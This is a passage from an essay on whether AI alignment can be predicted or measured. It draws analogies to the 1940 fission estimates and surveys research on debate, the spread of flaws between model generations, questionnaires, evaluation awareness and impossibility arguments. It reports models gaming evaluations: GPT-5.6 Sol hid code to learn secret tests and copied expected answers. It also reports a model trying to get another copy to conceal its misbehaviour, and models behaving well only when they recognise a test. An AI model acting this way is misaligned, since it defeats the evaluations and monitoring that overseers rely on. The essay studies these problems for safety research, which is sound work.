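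If the theorem applied to real systems, a developer could calculate how much human checking a system needs before building it. But the theorem assumes that the judge gets the last step right. A dishonest debater can choose which step to dispute, so the judge's worst mistakes matter more than their average accuracy. If people consistently misjudge one in every 100,000 steps, a calculation of a million steps contains about ten on which a dishonest debater could win.

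Many arguments also do not consist of steps that either side can list. Beth Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find, even though the honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol in which the honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in probability. It is not yet known whether real arguments about safety are stable.

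The experiments partly support the theory. Engels and colleagues found that stronger debaters did not mislead judges much more than weaker ones. But neither judges nor debaters improved with general ability on one of their four question sets, and their simple debates did not use the protocols in the proofs. *The Oversight Game* summarises earlier work by Kenton and colleagues (2024), in which weaker language models could judge stronger ones in some conditions but failed when the gap became too large.

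### Whether errors shrink or grow between generations

Developers increasingly use one model to train the next. It may write training examples, score answers, or choose and run the experiments. Each model can then pass some of its flaws on, and the process has the same form as a chain reaction. Let e be the rate of some flaw, such as how often a model deceives its users, in generation i:

e_(i+1) = k × e_i + c

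The factor k is the share of the flaw that passes to the next generation, and c is the amount that each round of training adds by itself. If k is below 1, the flaw settles at c/(1 − k). The factor k corresponds to the multiplication factor in a nuclear pile, and a pile below critical size also settles at a steady level when a source keeps feeding it neutrons. With k = 0.8 and c = 1 percent, the flaw settles at 5 percent. With k = 1.1 and the same c, a flaw that starts at 1 percent reaches 18.5 percent after ten generations and keeps growing.

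*Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) gives the best-known argument that k is below 1. A system is corrigible if it helps people to find and fix its mistakes. Christiano argued that a roughly corrigible system would want to become more corrigible, because the people it serves want that, and would build successors more corrigible than itself. Small errors would then shrink, so developers would only have to get the first system into a broad "basin of attraction" around acceptable systems.

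The argument depends on the system recognising its errors. A model that writes clumsy code can notice this and train its successor to write better code, but a model that flatters people may score flattering answers as helpful, so that its successor learns to flatter at least as much. For flaws in the model's judgment of good behaviour, k could be 1 or more even if it is well below 1 for everything else.

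One flaw can also increase another. Suppose that two flaws each pass on 70 percent of their rate to the next generation and also raise the other by 40 percent of their own rate. Either flaw would fade alone, but if they start at equal rates, both grow by 10 percent per generation. The calculation must therefore include spillover between traits, which Hunter and colleagues measured. A real estimate would need a table of these effects. The number to compare with 1 is the table's largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which the fastest-growing mixture of flaws multiplies each generation. Reactor physicists define the multiplication factor in the same way.

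Some experiments suggest that errors shrink when one model trains another. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With a training method that let it keep its own confident answers, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than its teacher. The result concerned mistakes that the teacher made from ignorance and that GPT-4 already knew enough to avoid. Anthropic reports, in a summary of *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, that Claude trained models by itself and found fixes for all ten categories of alignment failure it worked on, without making the models less capable. But improving scores on a known benchmark is easier than removing a flaw that no benchmark covers, which may be a flaw the trainer shares.

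Flaws can also pass between models through data that look harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. They repeated this with a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. The copy trained on those lists still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of open-ended questions, while models trained on an ordinary model's numbers almost never did.

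These results allow a very rough estimate of k. Betley and colleagues measured about 50 percent misaligned answers in GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code. If the teacher in the number experiment was equally misaligned, about a fifth of its misalignment passed through the lists. That puts k well below 1, but filtered lists of numbers are a very narrow channel. A model that writes its successor's training conversations and scores its answers can pass on flaws in many more ways. Chan and colleagues note that such synthetic data is becoming more important.

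The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts with the same parameters as its teacher, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher, or at least not away, whatever the data are about. Using a trainer from a different model family could therefore lower k for this channel, though the student could still learn flaws that are visible in the text.

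If capability grows exponentially, each step between models is larger than the last in absolute terms. Both k and c may then rise with each generation, in which case values measured on small models would be too low for large ones. This would weaken the comparison optimists make between the process and mathematical induction, which relies on each model being only slightly stronger than the one that checks it.

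Someone could still measure k on a small scale, as Fermi's group did with its small piles. A laboratory would plant a known flaw in a small model, let it help train a successor, repeat this for several generations without outside correction, and record the flaw's rate in each one. Outside correction would distort the measurement because, as *Minimal Oversight* argues, review can mask how competent an AI system is. A flaw that people removed by hand in every generation would seem to have a low k until they stopped. For current systems even the raw data are missing, and Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start recording how often AI systems subvert their instructions during research and how often their errors escape human review.

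## Whether a model's dispositions can be measured

Tracking a flaw through several generations of models requires measuring it in each one, and the formula for a class of failure depends on the same kind of measurement. Both require measuring dispositions, which are tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations. Three quantities could serve the purpose that the fission cross-section served in 1940: the strength of a trait, such as how often a model deceives its users; how much a given quantity of training data changes that trait; and the share of harmful actions that an overseer detects.

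Frisch guessed his cross-section badly, but different methods in different laboratories later agreed on its value. The value varies with the speed of the neutrons in a way that physicists can tabulate, and they know roughly how large their error is. A constant for alignment would also need agreement between methods, stability across contexts (or variation that follows a known pattern), and a known error.

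Two of the candidates look doubtful. Hunter and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning showed that the effect of training on a trait depends on the training method. An overseer's detection rate changed from game to game in the oversight experiments, and researchers can measure it only on faults they planted or found some other way. The strength of a trait should be the easiest to measure, because it concerns one finished model and requires no theory of training.

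### Questionnaires and behaviour

The easiest method is to ask the model, either with a personality questionnaire or with multiple-choice questions like those in AlignmentForecastBench. Models describe themselves consistently, but their descriptions are weak evidence of how they behave.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and asked each of 25 models every question 30 times. The answers were highly reliable by the usual statistical standards. Contreras then collected 2,500 free-form replies to ordinary requests. Three AI judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample. The people and the AI judges agreed fairly well about which models behaved in which ways, with an average correlation of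 0.51, but the models' own answers had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings.

Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Self-descriptions and people's ratings showed some agreement only on wordiness, with a correlation of 0.40, and a model's description of its own wordiness hardly predicted how many words it wrote. With 25 models, each of these correlations is uncertain by several tenths, but the upper limit on the average correlation was only 0.18. Contreras also compared plain statements with short scenarios about the same habits, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders.

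On one trait, responsiveness, the AI judges agreed with the models' self-descriptions much more than people did (0.53 against 0.18). A developer who checked a questionnaire only against AI judges could conclude that it worked. Many of the studies of spillover and emergent misalignment also rely on a judge model, so their scores may have a similar bias.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, offer an explanation for the consistency of the answers. Good questionnaires include statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". If F is the average answer to the first kind and R the average answer to the second, on a scale from 1 to 5, then

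trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

On a 1-to-5 agreement scale, an anxious person might answer 4 to an item describing anxiety and 2 to an item describing calm, for a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that agrees with everything might answer 4 to both, for a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality test to 56 models and compared them with about 21,000 people. Bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item.

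The models scored close to neutral on every trait, which suggests that they were ignoring the content of the statements. If they had instead shared nearly the same personality, the calculation could also have shown a large share of bias, because it only compares models with one another. Across 29 tests, including choices between gambles, a test looked reliable mainly when the trait and the bias favored different answers on few of its items. The choice of items can therefore largely determine a model's measured profile. The problem is smaller in stronger models, though most of the 56 models were open ones with at most 70 billion parameters, and the ten proprietary models were too few for firm conclusions.

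Some studies skip the self-description and look at what models recommend. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire items into about 2,300 situations in which a user asks for advice, and let 25 models answer in their own words. Models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. (The gap may be wider than earlier work suggested, because, according to *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), many earlier checks used tasks that closely resembled questionnaires.)

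Even on dilemmas that divided people evenly, a typical model gave the same recommendation more than nine times out of ten. So models have stable tendencies in a given situation, and researchers can measure them by observing what the models do. Researchers still have to decide how to score this behavior and show that a model acts the same way when nobody is testing it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

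The way a test is scored can greatly change the result, even for ability, which is usually easier to measure than conduct. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests leading AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

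| How METR scores the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

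The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a smaller discrepancy than the error of 1940. Better data corrected the 1940 estimate, but running more tasks here would narrow the intervals without showing which row of the table to use, because that depends on what the number is for. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success overstates the ability, since copying an answer doesn't show that the model can do the work. The two scores could serve as lower and upper limits, but METR can only mark down the cheating it detects, so undetected cheating would make even the lower limit of 11.3 hours too high.

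METR also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats. To judge what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors. (OpenAI had to approve METR's report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.) Anyone who used time horizons to calculate the capability gap between a system and its overseer would face the same choice of scoring rule.

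### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often that reasoning mentions a test. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and OpenAI published such a count in September 2025 for an experimental run from the training of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities before any safety training. Over the run, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

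Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, add that the model never wrote this during tests of its abilities. It also did not become significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked directly. The training seems to have changed how often the model considered whether it was being tested, rather than how well it could tell.

Awareness of being tested also affects behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, reports that covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers deleted passages about being in a test from a model's reasoning, and less common when they inserted such passages. Hobbhahn asks how far anyone can trust the roughly 80 percent of tests in which the model wrote nothing about being tested.

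Later measurements show that the answer depends on the method. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI applied three measures to GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each of GPT-5.2's transcripts came from a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, which means any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

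| Measure | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating on tasks | Real ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy calls it a test | 99.99% | 100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0.018% |
| The reasoning shows metagaming | 61.87% | 76.03% | 0.12% |

The measures capture somewhat different things, so they need not give equal numbers. But they also differ on which kind of test the model more readily recognizes as a test. It is the scheming tests when measured by the model's explicit statements, but the cheating tests when measured by metagaming.

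Asking a model directly has problems too, because its answers can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. The AUROC, the ranking score that Chen and colleagues used for their forecasts, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and newer models from the same company did better. But on two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 classed at most 5 percent of the transcripts as tests when asked about the motive behind the conversation, and more than 89 percent of the same transcripts when asked about its origin. The results also depended on which model had written the real conversations. Li and colleagues found that such choices can shift the results by more than the models differ from one another. They had no true value to check the results against, and they could not test whether the models answered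 honestly.

Anthropic's reports from 2026 add that a model's awareness of being tested often leaves no trace in its written reasoning. Anthropic describes the rates of this awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that the network activations of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview suggested that the model suspected a test in about 29 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests.

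### The argument that there is nothing to measure

Some of this evidence supports the stronger claim that a model able to recognise when it is being measured has no measurable disposition. Suppose one model always behaves well and another behaves well only when it recognises a test. Both behave well on every test the second model recognises, so no number of such tests can tell them apart, even if some were designed to catch the second model.

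The size of the problem depends on r, the share of tests that the model recognises. If it misbehaves at a rate p when it sees no sign of a test and never when it recognises one, the tests show a rate of

m = (1 − r) × p, so p = m / (1 − r)

Suppose the tests for scheming find misbehaviour 1 percent of the time, and the model misbehaves only when it does not recognise a test. The real rate is then 1 percent divided by 1 − r, where r is the share of tests the model recognises. If r is 26.8 percent, the real rate is 1.4 percent, a minor correction. If r is 61.87 percent, it is 2.6 percent. If r is 99.99 percent, the formula gives a rate far above 100 percent, so the assumption must be wrong, and a developer who trusted the tests at all would need another explanation for the failures. A clean record is more troubling, because the 3/n limit on the failure rate then counts only the tests that the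 model did not recognise. If r is 99.99 percent, only about one of 10,000 clean tests would count.

Researchers do not yet know where r lies between these values. Explicit statements give a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Li and colleagues treat the answers to a direct question as an upper limit, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted.

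The assumption that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test is also a worst case. At the end of the o3 run, in a test where the model could falsify safety records, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found misaligned actions in 95.2 percent of samples and metagaming in 54.9 percent. If both figures cover the same samples, at least 50.1 percent contained both, which is more than nine in ten of the samples with metagaming. In the final version of o3, misaligned actions fell to 0.7 percent and metagaming to 2.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model's aims had improved or it had learned not to write such reasoning down.

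A model that behaves well only under observation still has a measurable disposition, so the claim also goes too far in saying it has none. The disposition is conditional, much as a cross-section depends on the energy of the neutron. To measure it, researchers have to vary what the model takes to be true about its observers.

### Planting opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures reward-seeking by fine-tuning two copies of a model on synthetic news articles, papers and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward one style of programming while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite style. The second copy's documents swap the two preferences. The measure, called the grader gap, is how much more often the first copy uses the style its documents say graders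 reward than the second copy uses that same style. If the first copy uses it 90 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour.

In checkpoints from the o3 run, the gap grew as training went on. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more than the early checkpoint's on whether the documents had described graders as rewarding honesty or rewarding finished tasks.

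Højmark and colleagues then checked the method on models whose dispositions they knew. For a model that another group had trained to cheat, the gap on one programming style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. A second model had learned cheating less thoroughly, according to that group, and its gap changed far less. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

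Unlike most measures of a disposition, this one has been compared with a known answer. But the researchers calibrated it only on coding style, and a trait that researchers train into a model on purpose may be cruder than one that arises by accident. The extra fine-tuning may also change the disposition it is meant to measure, since almost all the fine-tuning in Hunter and colleagues' experiments shifted other traits as well.

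### Tests that resemble real use

A developer can instead try to build tests that the model cannot tell from ordinary work. Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write its own. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies to forecast how often each would occur after release, then compared the forecasts with what happened. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests and 5.4 percent of the real ones, so it probably could not tell them apart.

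OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) forecasts model behavior with a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 models in the study. Of the measures of conduct discussed here, this comes closest to having a known error, because the forecasts are checked against counts of real cases. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers can probably reduce.

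For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat the simple forecast overall, which was that every rate of misbehaviour would stay the same as in the previous model. But it was more accurate than that forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that limit would occur nearly 5,000 times a day in a product that handles a billion messages a day. The method also simulates only one reply at a time in chat, and old conversations do not show what people will ask of a more capable model. Chat logs are unlikely to contain the rare opportunities that matter most for a catastrophic failure, such as a chance to tamper with the training of a successor.

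Simulating work with software tools is harder because a replayed command could change a live system. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model comparing simulated sessions with real ones misidentified the simulated one as real only 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original code and past tool responses, this rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce.

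### Readings from inside the network

Researchers can also look in a model's activations for signs that it suspects a test, suppress them, and see whether its behaviour changes. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's results for that model. Suppressing these signs modestly increased its cooperation with harmful instructions and had little effect on most other tests. Anthropic says the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises a harmful request.

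Such experiments depend on researchers identifying the right signal. Schoen and Nitishinskaya pushed the activations of o3 and its training checkpoint along a direction meant to separate tests from real use, and got mixed results. In some cases, pushing either way removed the misaligned actions, which would be strange if the direction represented a single belief about being tested. They concluded that "test or real use" was probably the wrong concept for that model. The method also requires access to the network's activations, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

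### Records of deployed behaviour

The remaining option is to monitor models in actual use. In samples of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and of ChatGPT use, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 percent of the conversations and about 0.03 percent of the ChatGPT replies. These records involve no artificial test and can correct forecasts for the next model, but they arrive too late to estimate feasibility for the model that produced them. They also include only what a monitor caught, and a model might behave well in use because it expects monitoring. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that handles sensitive data and infers that nobody is logging its actions.

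METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had found faults in GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these, it would probably also catch more serious tendencies. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer such faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. It thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't check for this, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

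## Arguments that alignment cannot be predicted in principle

Most of the obstacles described so far are practical, and better research might remove them. Some writers make the stronger claim that no amount of research could let us reliably predict whether an advanced AI system will be aligned. Five arguments for this claim come up often, and each has one premise that is much weaker than the rest.

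### Undecidability

1. An AI system is a computer program, and being aligned is a property of what the program does.
2. Some programs have this property and others lack it.
3. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has a property of this kind.
4. Predicting alignment takes an algorithm that works for every program. (Weakest premise)

The third premise is Rice's theorem (1953), which follows from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a verifier could always tell whether a system would ever do harm. A programmer could then take any program and write a system that simulates it and does something harmful once the simulation finishes. That system does harm exactly when the original program stops, so the verifier would solve Turing's problem. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and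 colleagues, 2021) uses a reduction from Turing's problem to show that no algorithm can decide in general whether an AI system will harm people.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem but point out that developers choose which programs to build. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always stops. If its input is L bits long, a developer could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and pass each output to a judge function, a program that returns "true" if the output is acceptable. This would determine whether every output is acceptable, but not in any reasonable time. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 17,000 bits, and 2^17,000 has more than 5,000 digits. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the number of cases is closer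 to 2^80. A computer that checked a billion billion cases per second would finish in two weeks.

They also propose running the judge on every output and replacing any that it rejects with a stock answer that it accepts. The judge then accepts every final output, whatever the network has learned. This takes extra computation and makes some answers less useful, and the guarantee depends entirely on the judge. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. Building a judge that recognised every harmful answer to a hard question would require solving the oversight problem, so their guarantee moves the difficulty to building the judge.

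Agents bring back the original problem, because a program that calls a model again and again may never stop. One remedy is to charge for time, so that a system reaching state s at time t receives

U(t, s) = R(s) − αe^(βt)

where R is the value of the state and α and β set how fast the cost grows. If no state is worth more than 100 and the cost is e^(t/10), then from the 47th step on, continuing costs more than any result is worth. But this stops only a system that actually maximises U, and the CoinRun agents showed that a trained system can pursue something other than its reward. A step counter outside the network does not have this weakness. Melo and colleagues add that a system in the checkable class need not be aligned. Someone can check it, and the check may fail.

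*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that a certificate of alignment covers only one system at one moment. If the system can rewrite its own code, no algorithm can tell in general whether a safe version will still be safe after the next change. A supervising AI does not solve this, because only another AGI could audit an AGI (an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's), and the supervisor would need auditing too. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems that have stopped changing can hold a lasting certificate.

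This objection has the same gap as the original argument, since it too concerns an algorithm that works for every system. A developer could allow only changes that pass a check, or certify each new version separately. Gumbau Mezquita replies that such measures always sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. That is fair, but the theorems rule out only a verifier that is infallible, complete and fast at once. Frisch and Peierls's estimate was far from infallible, and giving a probability with an error range doesn't require infallibility. Undecidability excludes a universal guarantee of alignment but still allows estimates.

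### Irreducibility

1. An advanced AI system is a complex computation.
2. Some complex computations have no shortcut, so that anyone who wants the result has to carry out every step.
3. Advanced AI systems are computations of this kind.
4. Predicting whether a system is aligned means predicting its individual actions. (Weakest premise)

Stephen Wolfram popularised the second premise under the name of computational irreducibility. A standard example, also used in *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), is Rule 110, which governs a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule fits on one line, but finding the pattern after a million steps may require computing every step. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems by Kurt Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive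 AI system will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways.

*Taming the Fire of Intelligence* argues that developers cannot avoid predicting an AI system's actions by making sure that it has good values, because knowing its values already involves predicting some aspects of what it will do. The essay suggests that the hope of avoiding prediction in this way helped to shift attention from controlling AI systems to aligning them. Knowing a system's values does involve some prediction if a goal is a tendency that observers infer from choices. But predicting some aspects of behaviour is much easier than predicting every action, and the irreducibility argument applies only to the harder task.

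The 1940 estimate shows the difference because it did not depend on what any single neutron would do. In the critical sphere, 43 percent of neutrons had to cause a fission. If each neutron independently has that chance, the share that cause a fission typically varies by about 5 percentage points among 100 neutrons and by about 0.05 points among a million. *Mastering Uncertainty* gives the example of air, whose molecules move chaotically while its pressure, volume and temperature follow the simple law pV = nRT.

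*Mastering Uncertainty* goes too far in attributing irreducibility to a failure to find the right variables. The gas law doesn't predict where any molecule will be, and a quantity people care about may not have a law at a coarser scale. It is an empirical question whether the rate at which a model deceives its users is predictable, like the pressure of a gas, or unpredictable, like the position of one molecule. So far the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour in ordinary chat were typically accurate to within a factor of 1.5. But among 512 maze agents that differed only in their random seed, one had a strong preference that set it apart. A large model also comes from a single seed, so it could be a similar outlier.

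### Underdetermination

1. Observers can learn a system's preferences only from its behaviour.
2. Any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, given a suitable account of how the system turns preferences into actions.
3. Choosing the simplest explanation does not pick out the true preferences.
4. Nobody can predict a system's behaviour without knowing its preferences. (Weakest premise)

The second and third premises come from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, who were studying AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy. The policy π is the complete list of what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all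 of the person's skill, biases and mistakes, and an observer sees only the result:

π = p(R)

Take a chess player who loses every game. At least four explanations fit the moves equally well.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to win and plays badly | p | R |
| Wants to lose and succeeds | −p, which treats any reward as p would treat its opposite | −R |
| Wants nothing and moves out of habit | Always produces π, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
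| Wants to make exactly these moves | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the player makes, 0 for any other |

Simplicity would normally help to choose between these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest program that describes the explanation. Adding one short instruction to any planner and reward function gives a program that computes the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. The habit explanation and the one about wanting exactly these moves are almost that short, because each adds only a line or two to the policy. The sensible explanation is longer because it must also describe how the policy divides into wishes and mistakes. Wanting to lose is about as simple as wanting to win, since the two explanations differ only by a pair of minus signs.

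An AI system that looked for the simplest explanation of a person's behavior could end up serving the opposite of what that person wants. Parts of this argument are only semi-formal, because simplicity is measured by program length, which depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions, and that no observation can supply them. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree.

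The argument is weaker as an objection to prediction, because the theorem assumes an observer who already knows the policy in every situation. That observer can predict everything the chess player will do without knowing the reasons. The reasons matter if the planner changes. After a year of lessons, a player who wanted to win would win more often, while a player who wanted to lose would find cleverer ways to lose. Developers make their systems more capable with each version, so two explanations that fit today's model equally well may imply different behavior in the next one.

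In practice, observers also know only part of the policy. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that when a model can recognise tests, its behaviour in them cannot distinguish between two hypotheses that differ only about its behaviour outside them. The paper allows that additional assumptions or constraints could determine how the model behaves outside the tests, so it does not present the result as a universal impossibility.

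Every science needs assumptions of this kind, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measurements. Researchers can't deduce such an assumption from the data, but they can test what follows from it. Brown and Young assumed that an agent's choices depend on the difference between two scores, and they predicted about 90 percent of held-out choices. The first premise is also doubtful for AI, because a developer has the full training record and every parameter, which nobody has for a human being. Researchers could use that evidence to calculate which of two hypotheses training was more likely to produce, as singular learning theory tries to do.

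### Reflexivity

1. A capable system can find out what its developers predict about it, or work it out for itself.
2. It can then act on the prediction, for instance by doing the opposite.
3. For any method of prediction, there is therefore a possible system that proves it wrong.
4. The systems that developers build will be of this kind. (Weakest premise)

Melo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a librarian whose catalogue records whether each book will have a sequel. One author promises to look up the entry for their own book and do the opposite, so whatever the librarian writes there will be false. The equivalent AI model contains a copy of its verifier and runs it on itself, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if it is "misaligned".

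Melo and colleagues use this construction to explain undecidability, but it adds nothing mathematically to Rice's theorem. It applies to a real model only if the model can run the verifier, which is impossible if the verifier needs more computing power than the model has. The model must also have a reason to contradict the forecast. A chess program, for example, would not start losing because someone told it that it would win.

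A misaligned system would have a reason to prove its developers wrong when they forecast that it will misbehave, and could do so by behaving well while they watch. It would have no such reason when they forecast that it is safe, because it gains from that belief. Forecast errors would therefore mostly make the system look safer than it is, and averaging many forecasts would not cancel them out. Models' awareness of being evaluated already gives them some of the knowledge they would need to do this.

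A forecast can allow for its own effect. Let q be the forecast rate of misbehaviour and f(q) the actual rate once the model knows the forecast. Suppose that

f(q) = 0.02 − q/2

perhaps because the model expects closer checks when the forecast is high. A forecast of 2 percent is then wrong, because the actual rate falls to 1 percent. A forecast of 1.33 percent is right, because the model responds to it by misbehaving 1.33 percent of the time. If f has no jumps, there is always at least one forecast that comes true after its announcement, although the forecaster has to know f to find it. The contrary model in the librarian example escapes because it jumps from always behaving to always misbehaving, so forecast and behaviour never meet.

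Developers do not know f for any real model. They could instead calculate the worst that a system could do if it knew everything about how they predict and check it, just as cryptographers assume that the enemy knows how a cipher works. This would give an upper limit rather than an expected rate, and it would usually make oversight more expensive.

### The first critical try

1. Above some level of ability, a misaligned AI system could kill everyone.
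2. Developers can therefore learn from failures only below that level.
3. Some alignment problems appear only above it.
4. Nobody can predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has tested. (Weakest premise)

Yudkowsky makes the first three points in the essay *AGI Ruin*, which says that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Deception is the main example of a problem that appears late, since a system has to be quite capable before it can behave well in order to mislead its developers. If deception is about average in how late it appears, roughly half of the alignment problems of superhuman systems will first appear even later. Yudkowsky grants that researchers could try to produce these problems early, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, and their solutions would have to keep working in more capable systems.

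Yudkowsky argues that aligning a superintelligence is hard because people have limited time and only one attempt, not because it is impossible in principle. He writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

The fourth premise turns this practical worry into an argument against prediction, but physics shows that the premise is not true in general. Before July 1945, nobody had set off a nuclear explosion in air. Physicists relied on a calculation to rule out igniting the atmosphere, because a test that did so would have killed everyone. Fermi's group likewise predicted how a large pile would behave from measurements on piles too small to sustain a chain reaction. In both cases, a known theory connected the conditions people could test with those they could not. AI developers have no such theory for alignment,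 so the fourth premise does describe their position in 2026.

A prediction that has to be right the first time also needs a larger margin than the 1940 estimate did. Even the designers of Castle Bravo survived their mistake and could learn from it. If a plan depends on ten new things working, each with an independent 95 percent chance, the plan has only about a 60 percent chance of success.

The argument is strongest if danger arrives suddenly. If danger rises gradually, people will survive many failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and developers can learn from them. Yudkowsky answers that some problems may not appear in weaker systems, and that others may return in a stronger system after developers have apparently fixed them.

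### Learning mechanics

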